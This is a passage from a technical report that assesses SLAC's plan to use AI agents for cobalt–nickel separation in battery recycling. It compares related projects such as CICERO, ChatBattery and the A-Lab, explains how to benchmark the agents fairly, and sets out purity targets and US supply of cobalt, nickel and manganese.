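The second magnet solution contained far more iron than rare-earth metals (neodymium and praseodymium). The agent tried sodium hydroxide and sodium oxalate separately. Sodium oxalate separated the rare earths from iron very well, with a separation factor of about 200. At low doses, sodium hydroxide separated the metals reasonably well but recovered only 26 percent of the rare earths. At high doses, it also precipitated a lot of iron.

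The researchers then had the agent try to separate neodymium from praseodymium, its neighbour in the periodic table. The best separation factor was 1.35, which would raise neodymium's share of the two metals from about 80 percent in the original solution to only 84 percent. Reaching 99 percent would take 11 rounds at the same factor. The factor was highest when the agent used little oxalate, which left most of the metal in solution. Ritchhart and colleagues call the result competitive for a single round, which is fair because these two metals are notoriously hard to separate.

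### What CICERO shows about batteries

CICERO shows that agents can read about an unfamiliar mixture, propose a sensible separation and improve it using real measurements. SLAC hopes to do the same with battery waste. But PNNL did not test any battery waste, and the magnets it used were new ones of known grades, bought from commercial suppliers, although The Northern Miner's *US deploys AI agents to speed critical minerals recovery* describes them as spent. A new magnet is more like factory scrap than a dead battery, because its contents are known and it contains no electrolyte or glue.

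The two projects also have different aims. Ritchhart and colleagues wanted to find good settings for simple, cheap reactions, and they write that they were not trying to develop new knowledge or new separation chemistry. SLAC's project, according to its title, aims to discover what makes a separation selective, and CICERO's success is little evidence that agents can do that.

Ritchhart and colleagues also acknowledge that precipitation has limits. They write that specially designed materials, such as membranes and metal-binding molecules, are particularly suitable when the competing ions have similar chemistry. Cobalt and nickel ions are chemically similar.

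CICERO's speed is harder to judge. Team leader Elias Nakouzi told The Northern Miner that isolating one element can take months or years and that "we have reduced that time to days with CICERO." The work on the neodymium magnets took about three days, apparently not counting another three days to dissolve them or the time needed to build the system.

The team compared its results with published work and did not run a parallel campaign without AI. An earlier project, described in *Autonomous optimization of nonaqueous battery electrolytes via robotic experimentation and machine learning* (2021), did make such a comparison. It used a robot and a Bayesian optimizer to search for battery electrolytes with high conductivity, and the search was an estimated three times faster than a manual one. CICERO automates more of the work, including the reading and planning, so it may save more time. However,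 cutting years of work to days would require much more than a threefold speed-up.

### Machine learning on battery waste

Researchers have also applied AI directly to battery recycling. However, the two studies below did not use language-model agents, and both concern steps before the separation of cobalt from nickel.

Nogueira and colleagues trained a model to predict how much lithium, nickel, manganese and cobalt dissolves during leaching. They used 913 data points, of which 718 came from 22 papers and 195 were unpublished. Each point includes the cathode type, the acid, other conditions and the yields of the four metals. The data cover 12 acids, but over 65 percent of the points are for hydrochloric or sulphuric acid.

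This is a small dataset for machine learning, so the team trained the model to predict the difference in yield between two experiments. The 776 training points can form about 600,000 pairs, which gave the model far more examples to learn from. To predict the yield of a new experiment, the model compares it with every training point and averages the resulting estimates. The spread of those estimates also gives a rough measure of uncertainty.

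The model's average error on 137 data points held back for testing was 5.1 percentage points of yield. The error was larger for NMC622, at about 10 percentage points, and smaller for NMC811, at about 3. The team picked the test data at random, so much of it probably came from the same papers as the training data. A model can do well on such a test partly because it was trained on similar experiments from the same laboratory.

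Results were more mixed in a tougher test, in which the team measured leaching with six acids, including four that were not in the training data. The model predicted lithium, nickel and cobalt fairly well for most of the acids, but it overestimated manganese for all except hydrochloric. It also did badly with glycine, an amino acid. The glycine solution had a pH of 6.2, although glycine's dissociation constant suggests it would be fairly acidic.

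Nogueira and colleagues suggest that the manganese errors arose because dissolved manganese can react further and come back out of solution as a solid, and because the training data contained few examples of low manganese yields. The overestimated yields in *Crucible* may have a similar cause.

The model also leaves out copper, aluminium and other contaminants. It could help a recycler choose an acid, but it would be of little help in predicting what comes out of real black mass, and it does not cover separating the metals afterwards.

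In the second study, Emami and colleagues at the University of Turku and Aalto University in Finland simulated the separation of NMC powder from graphite. They tested three process designs, and eight processors could finish the 10,000 runs for each design in 3.4 hours.

The failed runs were especially informative. In the first design, a magnetic separator meant to remove the steel casing also removed NMC. The engineers weakened the magnet, changed what a sieve was used for, and later changed the first flotation stage. The table shows how the NMC product changed. Purity is by mass, and the starting mixture was 28.5 percent NMC.

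| Design | Average purity | Best purity | Best recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.0% | 56.5% | 60.7% |
| Second | 7.0% | 72.9% | 86.5% |
| Third | 47.3% | 95.2% | 66.3% |

The best purity and the best recovery in each row come from different settings. The 66.3 percent recovery and 95.7 percent purity appear to be separate maximums, although the paper's abstract describes them as a balance between the two. The team's final settings recovered 65.1 percent of the NMC at 90.9 percent purity.

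All these figures come from computer simulations. *Data-Driven Framework to Boost Battery Recycling* (Todorovic, Emami and colleagues, 2025), a conference abstract on the same work, also describes the recovery rates as simulated. Some of the chosen settings look impractical. For example, the mixture would spend over half an hour in each flotation tank, when 5 to 10 minutes is usually enough to separate the materials reasonably well. Long waits don't count against a setting unless the optimization includes their cost.

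The division of labour in this study could work for SLAC. The computer found where each design failed, and people who understood the equipment decided what to change.

### Agents that design battery materials

ChatBattery used agents to invent cathodes, and chemists then made and tested three of them. *Expert-Guided LLM Reasoning for Battery Discovery* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with eight stages and seven "agents", one of which is the human experts. Several of the others are ordinary software that searches databases or calculates properties. The main language model was GPT-3.5, which was already old at the time.

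The researchers asked the model to improve NMC811 by adding elements and changing the proportions of the existing ones. It produced 100 candidates, and the system narrowed them down as follows:

- Removing duplicates left 89.
- Keeping the formulas whose electric charges came closest to balancing left 29.
- Removing those with more than seven elements left 20.
- A language model compared the remaining candidates in pairs, judging which would have the higher voltage, and the team took the top three.

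The team then calculated the energies of the three materials with a machine-learning model, because full quantum calculations would have taken too long. All the energies were negative, which Liu, Xu and colleagues treat as a sign that the materials could exist. This is a weak test, because almost any solid that holds together would pass it. A more useful calculation would check whether each material is likely to break down into other compounds.

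The laboratory results are stronger evidence. The chemists made all three materials, although the first contained some unidentified impurities. By the third charging cycle, the materials stored 174, 169 and 160 milliamp-hours per gram, compared with about 135 for the team's NMC811. These are improvements of 28.8, 25.2 and 18.5 percent.

The baseline of 135 milliamp-hours per gram is low, however. Other laboratories commonly get 180 to 200 from NMC811, depending on how fast they discharge it. The new materials may therefore be better than this team's NMC811 but no better than a well-made commercial version. Three cycles are also too few to show whether a battery will last.

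It is hard to tell how much the agents contributed, because the team did not make any of the rejected candidates or any that chemists had picked without AI. The best material, with a 34 percent improvement, came from chemists who modified one of the AI's suggestions by hand. Liu, Xu and colleagues write that the work took a few months instead of the usual several years, but like PNNL, they had no parallel project to compare it with.

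They also found that most of the candidates were close to known materials, so ChatBattery seems better at improving known materials than at finding a new kind of chemistry. SLAC's goal is more ambitious, since it wants its agents to bring in ideas from distant fields. Newer models may be better at this, but the ChatBattery results don't show that they are.

The new cathodes could make recycling harder because they contain silicon, magnesium, calcium or boron as well as the usual metals, so a plant would have more elements to separate. Calcium is a particular problem in sulphuric acid because it forms gypsum, a solid that can clog equipment.

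More recent systems connect the agents directly to robots. In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory for Air-Sensitive Lithium Halide Spinel*, Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2026) used agents in an automated laboratory to study solid materials that conduct lithium ions. These materials react with air, so robots can evidently now handle fairly delicate chemistry.

### Where battery leachate is harder

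In all of these projects, people defined the problem narrowly and the AI searched within those limits. PNNL's researchers specified precipitation with cheap chemicals, ChatBattery's prompt listed the groups of elements to try, and the Finnish engineers redesigned the process themselves. Measurements also showed where predictions fell short, as with manganese. SLAC's plan to keep researchers in charge of the experiments fits this pattern. Battery leachate will still be more difficult than anything CICERO has handled.

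Cobalt and nickel are more alike than the metals CICERO separated best. Samarium ions, for example, have a charge of 3+ in solution and are much larger than cobalt ions, which have a charge of 2+. When the agents had to separate two similar metals, neodymium and praseodymium, the factor fell to 1.35. That result is probably the best guide to how well simple precipitation would separate cobalt from nickel.

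The SLAC team's target of 80 percent purity would require a much higher factor. By the CICERO team's definition, and counting only cobalt and nickel, a single precipitation would need a factor of 4 to get 80 percent pure cobalt from NMC111 and a factor of 32 to get it from NMC811.

**Solvent extraction needs closer pH control.** The PNNL researchers told the agent to estimate how much acid or alkali to add rather than measure the pH, which was good enough for their precipitations. In solvent extraction with a reagent such as Cyanex 272, a pH error of 0.1 changes a metal's distribution ratio by almost 60 percent. A robot doing solvent extraction would need to measure and adjust the pH in every well and cleanly separate tiny volumes of oil and water.

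CICERO worked on one target at a time, but a battery recycler wants to sell cobalt, nickel, manganese and preferably lithium. A step that gives very pure cobalt may be a bad choice if it contaminates the nickel, so agents would have to judge the whole sequence of steps. CICERO cannot yet go back and choose a different target or hypothesis when results are disappointing, though its developers plan to add this.

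CICERO's robot could run 96 experiments at once, so its agents could try many that failed. SLAC plans only a limited number, and people will carry them out, so its agents will need better first guesses.

**The existing methods are also harder to beat.** Chemists have worked for decades on separating cobalt from nickel, and conventional extraction already recovers over 99 percent of the cobalt from nickel-rich battery leachate. Chemists are still finding new methods, and Chemical & Engineering News (2026) reported that researchers had separated the two metals electrochemically using tartaric acid. SLAC's agents would need to find methods like this one and then improve on them.

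SLAC could still borrow some of PNNL's laboratory methods. CICERO's operators dissolved each solid and measured its metals directly, which avoids the subtraction that made Vieceli and colleagues' nickel figures noisy. PNNL also measured cobalt quickly from the light its solutions absorbed, and the results closely matched those from the mass spectrometer. Nickel absorbs mostly at other wavelengths, so a similar test might work on battery samples and let a small team check more of the agents' ideas.

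## What would show that the project had succeeded?

Reaching 80 percent purity would show very little unless the team also stated which metal it had purified, what material it had started with and how it had calculated the percentage. It would be better evidence if the agents cleanly separated cobalt from real, nickel-rich battery waste in fewer experiments than chemists or ordinary software needed for the same task.

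### How hard is 80 percent?

A recycler could meet the target for nickel from NMC811 batteries without separating the nickel from cobalt. Eight of every ten transition-metal atoms in NMC811 are nickel, so a solution of this cathode is already 80 percent nickel by moles and needs no separation if only nickel, manganese and cobalt count. If lithium counts too, nickel makes up only 40 percent, because the cathode has one lithium atom for every atom of the other three metals. Removing the lithium brings nickel back to 80 percent, and Mazur and Penha came close to doing this when they precipitated nickel, cobalt and manganese together.

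Cobalt is a different matter. It makes up 10 percent of the three metals in NMC811, a ratio of one part cobalt to nine parts of the others. At 80 percent purity the ratio is four to one, which is 36 times higher. If a metal starts as a fraction x of the three, its ratio to the other two has to rise by a factor of

4 × (1 − x) / x

| Feed | Cobalt at the start | Increase needed for cobalt | Nickel at the start | Increase needed for nickel |
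|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMC111 | 33% | 8-fold | 33% | 8-fold |
| NMC622 | 20% | 16-fold | 60% | 2.7-fold |
| NMC811 | 10% | 36-fold | 80% | None |

The figures for manganese are the same as those for cobalt. They are higher than the factors of 4 and 32 in the comparison with CICERO, which left manganese out.

Earlier steps can also account for much of the cobalt's purity. After Vieceli and colleagues removed the manganese from their leachate, it held over four times as much cobalt as nickel, so cobalt made up more than 80 percent of the two metals combined before they extracted any cobalt.

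The other unknown is whether the 80 percent refers to the metals in the product or to the whole product. Eighty percent of the whole product's mass would be almost impossible to reach with the compounds recyclers usually make. Pure cobalt hydroxide is 63 percent cobalt, and even the simplest oxide, CoO, is only 79 percent. The corresponding oxides of nickel and manganese also fall just short of 80. The team would have to produce the metal itself, for instance by passing a current through the solution. The team therefore probably means a share of the metals, but it should say so and specify whether lithium, sodium and aluminium count.

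### Comparison with what battery makers buy

Cathode manufacturers usually buy nickel and cobalt as sulphates. Shanghai Metals Market's *Spot Battery-Grade Nickel Sulphate Price* (2025) specifies at least 22 percent nickel, close to the 22.3 percent in pure crystals, and at most 0.002 percent cobalt and 0.001 percent manganese. For cobalt sulphate, Shanghai Metals Market's *SMM Cobalt Sulphate Index Methodology Standards* (2024) requires at least 20.5 percent cobalt and at most 0.001 percent nickel.

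Recyclers can also sell less refined products. The price-reporting agency Argus (2026) publishes specifications for several, including mixed hydroxide precipitate, a nickel-rich solid that refiners buy as a raw material. Argus prices the cobalt in this material as a percentage of the refined cobalt price. The last column of the table is calculated from these specifications and includes only nickel and cobalt.

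| Product | Specification by mass | Main metal as a share of nickel plus cobalt |
|---|---|---|
| NMC black mass | 10–25% nickel, 5–10% cobalt | 50–83% nickel |
| Mixed hydroxide precipitate | 30–40% nickel, 2–5% cobalt | 86–95% nickel |
| Battery-grade nickel sulphate | At least 22% nickel, at most 0.002% cobalt | 99.99% nickel |
| Battery-grade cobalt sulphate | At least 20.5% cobalt, at most 0.001% nickel | 99.995% cobalt |

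A nickel product that barely met SLAC's target would be less pure, by this measure, than the mixed hydroxide that refiners already buy, and some black mass would meet the target before it was dissolved.

A cobalt product at 80 percent purity would be more of an achievement, though still far from battery grade. If the other 20 percent were all nickel, the ratio of nickel to cobalt would have to fall by another factor of about 5,000 to reach that grade. In the earlier worked example, two extractions were enough to pass 80 percent, but reaching the battery-grade limit would take six. Despite AZoM's headline, the battery trade would not call an 80 percent product high-purity. The heading in Anderson's announcement is more accurate because it refers only to agents that "improve metal purity".

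Individual impurities also matter, because even an amount that hardly changes the overall purity can spoil a battery material. China's industry standard, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Nickel sulfate for battery materials* (2021), requires manufacturers to test every batch for ten other metals, oil, magnetic particles and water-insoluble matter. Oil is a particular concern after solvent extraction. SLAC's product would not need to pass all these tests in a nine-month trial, but the team should publish a full list of what it contains so that a refiner could judge how much work remains.

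Recycled nickel sulphate that meets the chemical limits may still not earn the quoted price. One of Fastmarkets' Chinese prices excludes material made from recycled feed, according to its *Clarification of methodology for nickel sulfate*. Buyers can still choose recycled material, but that benchmark is a poor guide to what a recycler would get for it.

### The case for a modest target

The strongest reason to aim for only 80 percent in a short trial is that a high target would discourage new ideas. A team that had to reach 99.9 percent in nine months would sensibly use Cyanex 272, tune the acidity and add more stages, and it would learn little about chemical drivers. With a lower target, the agents can propose an unfamiliar reagent and the chemists can quickly find out whether it is at all selective for cobalt.

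A rough first separation can also be useful by itself, because recyclers already know how to purify a fairly clean solution. A cheap step that took dirty NMC811 leachate to 80 percent cobalt would leave much less nickel for the later, more expensive steps to remove. Other exploratory laboratories also use low thresholds. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes a robotic laboratory that stopped looking for a better recipe once the target made up more than half of the product.

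These arguments support 80 percent as a threshold for deciding which routes deserve more work. It isn't a good measure of success, because existing methods can already pass it easily. Cheng and colleagues reported over 97 percent for battery metals. If SLAC's best route reaches 82 percent, its value will depend on what it does better than other methods.

### Yield, reagents, waste and cost

Purity is easy to improve if everything else is allowed to get worse. Suppose two routes each start with a litre of leachate containing 5 grams of cobalt, and each uses 144 grams of sodium hydroxide, the amount Mazur and Penha needed per litre.

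| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Cobalt purity | 80% | 75% |
| Cobalt yield | 30% | 90% |
| Cobalt recovered | 1.5 g | 4.5 g |
| Sodium hydroxide per gram of cobalt | 96 g | 32 g |

Only route A meets the target, but most recyclers would prefer route B because it recovers three times as much cobalt from the same chemicals, and one more purification step would probably raise the purity well past 80 percent. Route A could still make sense if the leftover cobalt were easy to recover by treating the solution again, in which case the team should report the total cobalt recovered after that second treatment.

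The best check on a yield is a mass balance. The researchers measure how much of each metal is in the product, the leftover solution, the washings and any oil. For each metal, the total should match the amount in the feed. If 15 percent of the nickel is missing, either a measurement is wrong or the nickel is somewhere they didn't measure, such as in a film on the glass. A mass balance would also show what happened to the other metals. A route that gives clean cobalt but contaminates the nickel with a new reagent still leaves the nickel to be purified.

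The team should also show whether its routes use fewer chemicals and produce less waste than existing ones. The simplest measures are the kilograms of each reagent used, and of salt and wastewater produced, per kilogram of metal recovered. For a solvent or extractant that the process reuses, the important measure is the amount lost or degraded per cycle. A few laboratory runs can't give a reliable cost for a full plant, but multiplying the reagent quantities by their prices gives a minimum cost. The team can reject a route without a detailed engineering study if the chemicals alone cost more than the cobalt is worth.

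### Designing a fair comparison

Finding an excellent recovery route would not show that the agents were responsible for it. The team plans a benchmark but has not published how it will carry it out. A fair test would need to compare the agents with several alternatives, because each comparison would show something different.

| Competitor | What beating it would show |
|---|---|
| Chemists using ordinary literature search | The agents find better ideas, or find them faster |
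| Statistical design of experiments, which plans a set of runs that vary several settings together | Learning from each result is better than planning every run at the start |
| Bayesian optimization without a language model | The language models add something that ordinary software does not |
| The best published method, such as extraction with Cyanex 272 | The resulting chemistry is an improvement |

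The comparison with Bayesian optimization is the most important one for a project about AI agents, and would be the easiest to leave out. If ordinary optimization software finds equally good conditions, a recycler has no reason to pay for agents to choose them. The agents might still be useful for suggesting reagents to try.

The team should test every method on the same feed, because leachates vary so much that a method tested on a cleaner batch would have an unfair advantage. The team could make one large batch of leachate from real black mass, analyse it and divide it up for the tests. The same people should run all the experiments with the same instruments, ideally without knowing which method each run came from. If SLAC tested the agents' proposals and USC tested the conventional ones, differences between the laboratories would look like differences between the methods.

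Each method should also get the same number of experiments, which is hard to arrange when some methods start with data from earlier work. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews such comparisons, including one by Bateni and colleagues, who were looking for brightly glowing nanocrystals. A conventional plan of 150 experiments reached a score of 151 percent, and an optimizer reached 158 percent after four rounds. The review lists the optimizer as 37.5 times faster, apparently by dividing 150 by four. But the optimizer had learned from those 150 experiments, and if they count towards its total, most of the advantage disappears.

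The equivalent at SLAC would be to give the agents preliminary test results that the chemists don't get. Calculations are another hidden resource. If the agents replace some experiments with calculations, the team should report how much computing and staff time the calculations took, and allow comparable calculations in the other methods that can use them.

Before it starts, the team should write down the target metal, the basis for purity, the minimum yield, the number of experiments and how it will choose the winner. Otherwise it would be tempted to pick the measure on which the agents did best, perhaps without anyone noticing.

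Repeats are essential because the best result in a series is usually partly luck. Suppose 20 sets of conditions all give a true purity of 75 percent, and random error in each run is typically 3 points. The best of the 20 will read about 81 percent on average, and the team will appear to have met its target. The researchers should therefore repeat the best run several times with fresh solution and report the average of the repeats, excluding the original result.

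The team should also run each search twice, since a method can get a lucky start. Four methods with 20 experiments per search would then need 160 experiments. At eight a day, this would take four working weeks, which seems possible in a nine-month project. Two searches per method could reveal only large differences, though, and the team should report that limitation.

Researchers can get more repeats through what Adesiji and colleagues call retrospective benchmarking. They collect a table of finished experiments, and each method chooses experiments from the table instead of running them in a laboratory. Software can repeat this search hundreds of times at almost no cost. Because a method can only choose experiments that someone has already done, this works for comparing ways to tune the acidity but can't test whether agents would think of a new reagent.

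### Separating the agents' contribution from the chemists'

SLAC's researchers will choose which proposals to test, so a high success rate could be partly due to their judgment. Suppose the agents propose 50 routes, of which five would work. The researchers pick five to test, and three succeed. They could truthfully say that three out of five AI proposals worked, but the success rate for the agents' full list was 10 percent, and the researchers' selection raised it to 60 percent.

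The team could measure this by testing a few randomly chosen proposals from the agents alongside the chemists' favourites. These tests would also identify some of the good routes that the chemists had wrongly rejected. The team could also mix the agents' proposals with a second list, compiled by ordinary literature search, and ask the same chemists to choose from the combined list. Someone would have to rewrite all the proposals in a standard format first, because chemists can often recognise a language model's prose. If the routes the chemists pick from each list are equally successful, the agents have not added much to an ordinary literature search.

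It also matters whether the answer was already known. A language model has probably read that Cyanex 272 separates cobalt from nickel, and an agent that proposes it has retrieved a fact. This can be valuable, since the project is partly a test of literature search, but the team should not count it as a discovery. Before testing a route, an expert from outside the project could sort it into one of three groups:

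- someone has already used it on battery leachate
- someone has used it elsewhere, for example on an ore, and the agents have adapted it
- a careful search finds no earlier use

The project probably has the best chance of success with the middle group, because its agents are meant to connect battery recycling to distant fields. The most useful evidence for these routes would be how the agents had to change the original method to make it work in acid.

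Published results can also distort a retrospective test. If the table of experiments comes from a paper, the best result may have been in the language model's training data. The agents would then seem to search more efficiently than an ordinary optimizer, which starts without that information. Using unpublished measurements from the team's own leachate would avoid this.

### How to measure the speed-up

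Researchers who build automated laboratories use two numbers to compare search methods. The acceleration factor, AF, compares how many experiments two methods need to reach the same result:

AF = experiments the reference method needs / experiments the new method needs

The enhancement factor, EF, compares the best results after the same number of experiments:

EF = best result from the new method / best result from the reference method

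SLAC could naturally use the acceleration factor to report the "discovery speedup" that the Department of Energy lists as an example of AI advantage. The made-up results below show how both numbers work. Each purity is the best so far, and the number of experiments shown is how many each method took to first reach it.

| Experiments | Agents | Reference | EF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 50% | 1.24 |
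| 8 | 70% | 56% | 1.25 |
| 10 | 80% | 60% | 1.33 |
| 20 | 85% | 70% | 1.21 |
| 30 | 86% | 80% | 1.08 |

The agents reach 80 percent after 10 experiments and the reference after 30, so the acceleration factor is 3. For a target of 70 percent, it would be 20/8, or 2.5. For 85 percent, the factor must be more than 1.5, but its exact value is unknown because the reference has not reached that target after 30 experiments.

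The enhancement factor peaks at 10 experiments and then falls as the reference catches up. It also depends on how the team expresses its results. If one method reaches 99 percent purity and another 90, the enhancement factor is only 1.1. Expressed as the ratio of cobalt to impurities, the same results are 99 to 1 and 9 to 1, and the factor is 11. The acceleration factor doesn't have this problem, because changing the scale doesn't change how many experiments each method needs to reach the target.

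In one example from the review, Gongora and colleagues used an optimizer to find tough 3D structures and compared it with testing a grid of 600 designs. The acceleration factor was 18 when the target was the best result from the grid, and 56.25 when the target was the best result the optimizer found in a fixed time. The enhancement factor was about 1.2. The same project could therefore report that its method was 18 times faster, 56 times faster or 20 percent better, so SLAC should publish the full table of results to let readers calculate the number they need.

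Neither factor measures time directly. Chemists can run a planned set of 20 experiments side by side in a few days, while an agent that waits for each result before choosing the next experiment might take two weeks to run ten. The agent would have an acceleration factor of 2 and still finish later. SLAC should also report the number of rounds of experiments and the total time, including the weeks spent setting up the agents.

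### What earlier benchmarks found

Adesiji and colleagues collected 63 benchmarks from 42 studies. The acceleration factors ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6, and tended to be larger when there were more settings to adjust. Most of the studies compared an optimizer with random choice, so the median doesn't mean that AI makes a chemist six times faster. Only two of the 33 acceleration factors in the review's list involve a human. In one of those, the only setting to adjust was the temperature of a synthesis, which left little for the software to improve. People needed 13 or 14 tries to find the best temperature and the optimizer needed ten, a factor of 1.3.

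Choosing experiments at random is a weak baseline, but it helps show how difficult a target is. If a fraction p of possible conditions would meet the target, the chance that n random experiments all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. A better-than-even chance of success takes 14 experiments when p is 5 percent and 69 when p is 1 percent. If SLAC's target were as easy as the 5 percent case, even a perfect method could save only about a dozen experiments, and the team would need a harder target to show a large advantage.

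In the most relevant comparison in the review, Shields and colleagues tested an optimizer against 50 expert chemists at finding the conditions that gave the highest yield for a reaction, with ten dimensions to search. The chemists' yields were 15 percent higher on average in the first five experiments, but the optimizer was ahead by the 15th. Within 50 experiments it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did.

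This suggests that the length of the test could determine which method wins. Language-model agents are trained on a lot of chemistry, so like the experts, they may start well. A comparison that stopped after five experiments could show them beating an ordinary optimizer that would have overtaken them by the fifteenth. This could happen here, because SLAC plans only a limited number of experiments. The result could still be fair if experiments on battery waste are so slow that no one would run 15, but the team should then claim only that the agents are better at getting started.

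Adesiji and colleagues found that the enhancement factor usually peaks at 10 to 20 experiments per setting. For a solvent extraction with four settings, such as pH, temperature, extractant concentration and the ratio of oil to water, this would mean 40 to 80 experiments. A shorter trial might underestimate how useful an optimizer can be. In the review's simulations, noisy measurements also sharply increased the number of experiments needed for the most complicated searches. Given how much the nickel figures varied between Vieceli and colleagues' identical runs, better measurements might speed up SLAC's project as much as better agents would.

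### Why outsiders should check the results

The A-Lab, Berkeley Lab's robotic laboratory for making inorganic powders, shows what can go wrong when the same system runs the experiments and judges the results. Its robots mixed and heated the ingredients. Software then identified the products by X-ray diffraction, since each crystal scatters X-rays in a characteristic pattern. The original abstract of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023) reported 41 "novel compounds" from 58 targets in 17 days.

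Other chemists soon questioned both the identifications and the word "novel". Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, used the work to illustrate the pitfalls of materials discovery. Diffraction patterns can be ambiguous, especially when a sample contains several compounds or when the target resembles something already known. Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, defended the results. According to Chemistry World, he accepted that a human could analyse the patterns better but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

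In *Author Correction*, published in Nature in January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues acknowledge that their claims of novelty were "subject to misinterpretation". They replaced "novel" with "inorganic" in the paper's title and explain that the targets were new to the lab, meaning absent from the data used to train its recipe-writing software. They also reanalysed all the diffraction patterns by hand, which confirmed 36 of the 57 targets that the paper now counts and left four inconclusive. Many of the 36 samples contained prominent by-products.

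Most of the A-Lab's results therefore survived, and a later review, *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), still treats the work as evidence that robots can carry out such a campaign. But the correction came nearly 26 months after the paper. SLAC's project lasts nine months, and the DOE will make its go/no-go decision long before such a dispute could be settled, so the checks need to be part of the project from the start.

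Purity is easier to verify than crystal structure because a mass spectrometer measures the amount of each metal directly. The team could send coded samples to another laboratory, including a few of known composition to test that laboratory's accuracy. The team would still need X-ray analysis of the solids to explain why a separation worked. A precipitate that is 80 percent cobalt could be a mixture of cobalt hydroxide and nickel hydroxide crystals, or a single type of crystal in which nickel replaces some of the cobalt. The two would have the same purity but need different improvements, and SLAC has some of the best X-ray equipment in the world for telling them apart.

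The most convincing check would be for another laboratory to follow the written recipe with a different batch of battery waste. Even one outside repeat of the best route would help show whether the result depended on a particular leachate or on something the SLAC chemists did but didn't write down. SLAC has some experience with this kind of work. It led a study in which four laboratories worked together to make sure that data for training AI on catalysts was reproducible, according to a news brief linked from Anderson's announcement.

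## How much of the US supply could spent batteries provide?

Retired electric-car batteries could supply roughly 6 percent of the cobalt the United States uses today and perhaps a quarter by 2035, if recyclers collected most of them and refined the metal in the country. Their share of the newly produced nickel the country uses could rise from under 2 percent to about 17 percent. Their share of manganese would probably stay below 1 percent because steelmakers use so much of it. The 2035 figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two, mainly because forecasters disagree about how many batteries will be retired.

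### What the country uses now

The US Geological Survey (USGS) estimates supply and demand for each metal every year. The 2025 figures below come from Ewing's *Cobalt* (2026), Stewart's *Nickel* (2026) and Kim's *Manganese* (2026).

| | Cobalt | Nickel | Manganese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption (tonnes) | 8,000 | 220,000, including 90,000 of primary nickel | 640,000 |
| US mine production (tonnes) | 300 | 10,000 | None |
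| Net import reliance | 79% | 41%, or nearly 100% without scrap | 100% |
| Share of consumption from scrap | 25% | About 60% | Negligible |
| Main foreign suppliers | Norway, Finland, Canada, Japan | Canada, Norway, Australia, Brazil (primary nickel) | Gabon, South Africa, Malaysia, Australia |

About half of the cobalt goes into superalloys, mainly for jet engines, and a quarter into chemicals. The Eagle Mine in Michigan is the only US mine that produces cobalt, and its owner exports the concentrate for processing, so US cobalt users depend on imports and scrap. The import figure is a little higher than expected from the scrap figure because Ewing calculates it from a different measure of consumption, which was 9,600 tonnes in 2025. Imports jumped that year, probably in part because buyers were worried about a Congolese export ban.

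Nickel looks less dependent on imports because of stainless steel. Steel and other alloys typically account for more than 85 percent of US nickel consumption, and most recycled nickel goes back into them, so primary nickel, which comes from ore, is the better comparison for batteries. The Eagle Mine exports its nickel concentrate, and the last US primary nickel refinery closed in 1985.

The United States has not mined manganese ore of ordinary grade since 1970. Steelmaking uses more than 90 percent of US manganese, according to the USGS yearbook for 2023. Steel recyclers recover some manganese along with the iron, but almost no one recycles scrap specifically for its manganese.

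### Who mines the metals and who refines them

China mines little cobalt, nickel or manganese. By Ewing's figures, Congo produced 73 percent of the world's mined cobalt in 2025 and China less than 1 percent. Indonesia mined about two-thirds of the nickel, and South Africa and Gabon together mined over 60 percent of the manganese.

China's strength is in refining, which turns ore and intermediate products into metals and chemicals that manufacturers can use. China produced 79 percent of the world's refined cobalt in 2025, according to the Cobalt Institute's *Cobalt Market Report 2025* (2026). Indonesia leads in refined nickel, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026), but most battery-grade nickel sulphate comes from China, according to a separate IEA outlook. China also made 69 percent of the world's manganese ferroalloys, the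 form steelmakers use, according to the USGS yearbook. It controls the supply chain for manganese sulphate, the form battery makers use, according to Engineering News' *Lack of geographic diversification in critical minerals supply a cause for concern*.

The United States buys most of its cobalt and primary nickel from other countries, many of them allies. Its battery factories are more vulnerable to supply disruptions because they import most of their components, mainly from China. A recycler that sold mixed metals abroad for refining would therefore do little to reduce this dependence. Separating the metals in the United States, the step SLAC is working on, would help more.

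### How much metal one battery holds

The chemistry of the cathode gives a way to check Anderson's statement that a spent electric-car battery holds "tens of pounds" of these metals. At 190 milliamp-hours per gram, the middle of the usual range for NMC811, and an average of 3.7 volts, a kilogram of the powder stores

190 × 3.7 = 703 watt-hours, or about 0.70 kilowatt-hours (kWh)

A battery therefore needs about 1.42 kilograms of NMC811 per kWh, 48 percent of it nickel and 6 percent cobalt. The same calculation for NMC622, which stores about 175 milliamp-hours per gram, gives 1.54 kilograms per kWh.

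The average battery pack in new US battery-electric cars was 90 kWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026*. Cars retiring now mostly have smaller packs with more cobalt, so the table also includes a 50 kWh NMC622 pack.

| | NMC622, per kWh | NMC811, per kWh | Older 50 kWh NMC622 pack | New 90 kWh NMC811 pack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nickel | 0.56 kg | 0.69 kg | 28 kg | 62 kg |
| Cobalt | 0.19 kg | 0.09 kg | 9 kg | 8 kg |
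| Manganese | 0.18 kg | 0.08 kg | 9 kg | 7 kg |
| Total | 0.92 kg | 0.85 kg | 46 kg (102 pounds) | 77 kg (169 pounds) |

"Tens of pounds" therefore understates the metal in a full-size NMC pack. The phrase fits a plug-in hybrid, whose battery averages less than 20 kWh in the United States and would hold up to about 38 pounds of the three metals. Most of the weight is nickel. The new pack stores nearly twice as much energy as the older one but contains less cobalt, only about 17 pounds.

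### How many batteries will retire

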